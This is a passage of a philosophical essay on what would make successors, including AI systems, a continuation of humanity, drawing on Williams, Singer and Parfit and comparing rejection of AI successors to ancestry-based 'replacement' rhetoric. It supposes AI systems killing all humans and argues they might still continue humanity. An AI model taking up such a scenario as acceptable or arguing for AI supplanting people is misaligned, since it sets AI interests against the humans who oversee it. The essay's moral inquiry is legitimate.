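Biological descent alone is a weak criterion. The babies built from bottled chemicals had no material link with their parents, and it was hard to see what anyone had lost. People who want descendants mostly want what usually comes with them, such as a shared life and someone to hand things on to. Descent does have one principled use, though. Williams criticises Peter Singer, who would judge how wrong it is to kill a creature by its own mental powers, such as self-awareness. If we count everyone born to human parents as one of us, nobody has to pass a test of those powers. This gives us a reason to include every human being, but no reason to exclude anyone else.

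Anyone who makes something that can suffer has responsibilities toward it, however little it resembles them. These responsibilities give us a reason to care about what we create, but they don't make it a continuation of us. Victor Frankenstein, for example, owed his creature a great deal, but it didn't continue his family.

We have a better reason to care about cultural transmission than about biological descent, because only those who have taken on our promises and projects can keep or finish them, whether or not they descend from us. But to be consistent, we would also have to count machines that took part in our culture as fully as immigrants' children do, even any that later turned against us.

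Likeness of mind matters because a being that can suffer, love or hope has a claim on anyone's concern. But it has that claim wherever it came from, so likeness can't explain why we should care about our own successors in particular. Shared values can't explain this either, because they would make us as glad about kind strangers as about a successor.

Psychological connectedness has the best-developed justification of the criteria, at least for persons. Parfit's man who divides keeps nearly everything he had reason to care about in his own future, and the argument doesn't rely on anything that merely happens to accompany connectedness. The justification is weaker for humanity, because none of us can look forward to humanity's experiences as our own. The remaining reason is that successors can act on our particular plans, promises and loves because we had them, which is also much of why cultural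 transmission matters.

Gradual overlap matters only because of what happens during it. We have reason to want newcomers to arrive slowly if they use the time to learn from us, and if people can still object to mistakes. If neither is true, a slow succession is no better than a fast one.

These results make it harder to hold that humanity would survive if some humans killed everyone else, but not if AI systems killed everyone. Suppose the AI systems had learned from the same culture and could feel everything the human killers felt. The main differences left would be birth and bodies. We could then conclude that the AI systems would continue humanity, horrible as that is, or that the human killers would not. Anyone who wants to keep both original judgments has to say, as Williams does, that "they're human" is a reason that needs no further support.

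### Families, races and species

Partiality to one's family rarely needs defending, and it usually rests on a shared history. A mother has sat up with her sick daughter and taught her to swim. Two strangers who learn from a DNA test that they are cousins don't suddenly owe each other much. Nobody has shared a life with eight billion people, so in this respect favouring humanity is more like favouring one's race than one's family.

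Williams distinguished preferring humans from racism on the grounds that the people racists exclude could ask for a justification, and there was no good one to give, whereas other animals can't ask. He thought it significant that we have only had to justify our preference to fellow humans. AI systems can already produce such a request, whether or not there is anyone there who cares about the answer. If some future system did care, people who told it only that it wasn't human would be in the same position as racists when their victims first demanded reasons.

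People can want their own kind to continue without treating others worse. Welsh speakers who want their language to last do no wrong to English speakers. But white nationalists who warn of "replacement" also say they only want their people to continue. Many of the newcomers they object to speak the country's language, work in its hospitals and send their children to its schools. By cultural standards the country continues through these newcomers, and they count as replacements only if the test is ancestry.

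People who would reject every AI successor because it had no human parents are relying on the same test. An AI system could not change its parentage, but if we told it that it would abandon our promises and projects as soon as we had gone, it could dispute the evidence or start keeping the promises and continuing the projects.
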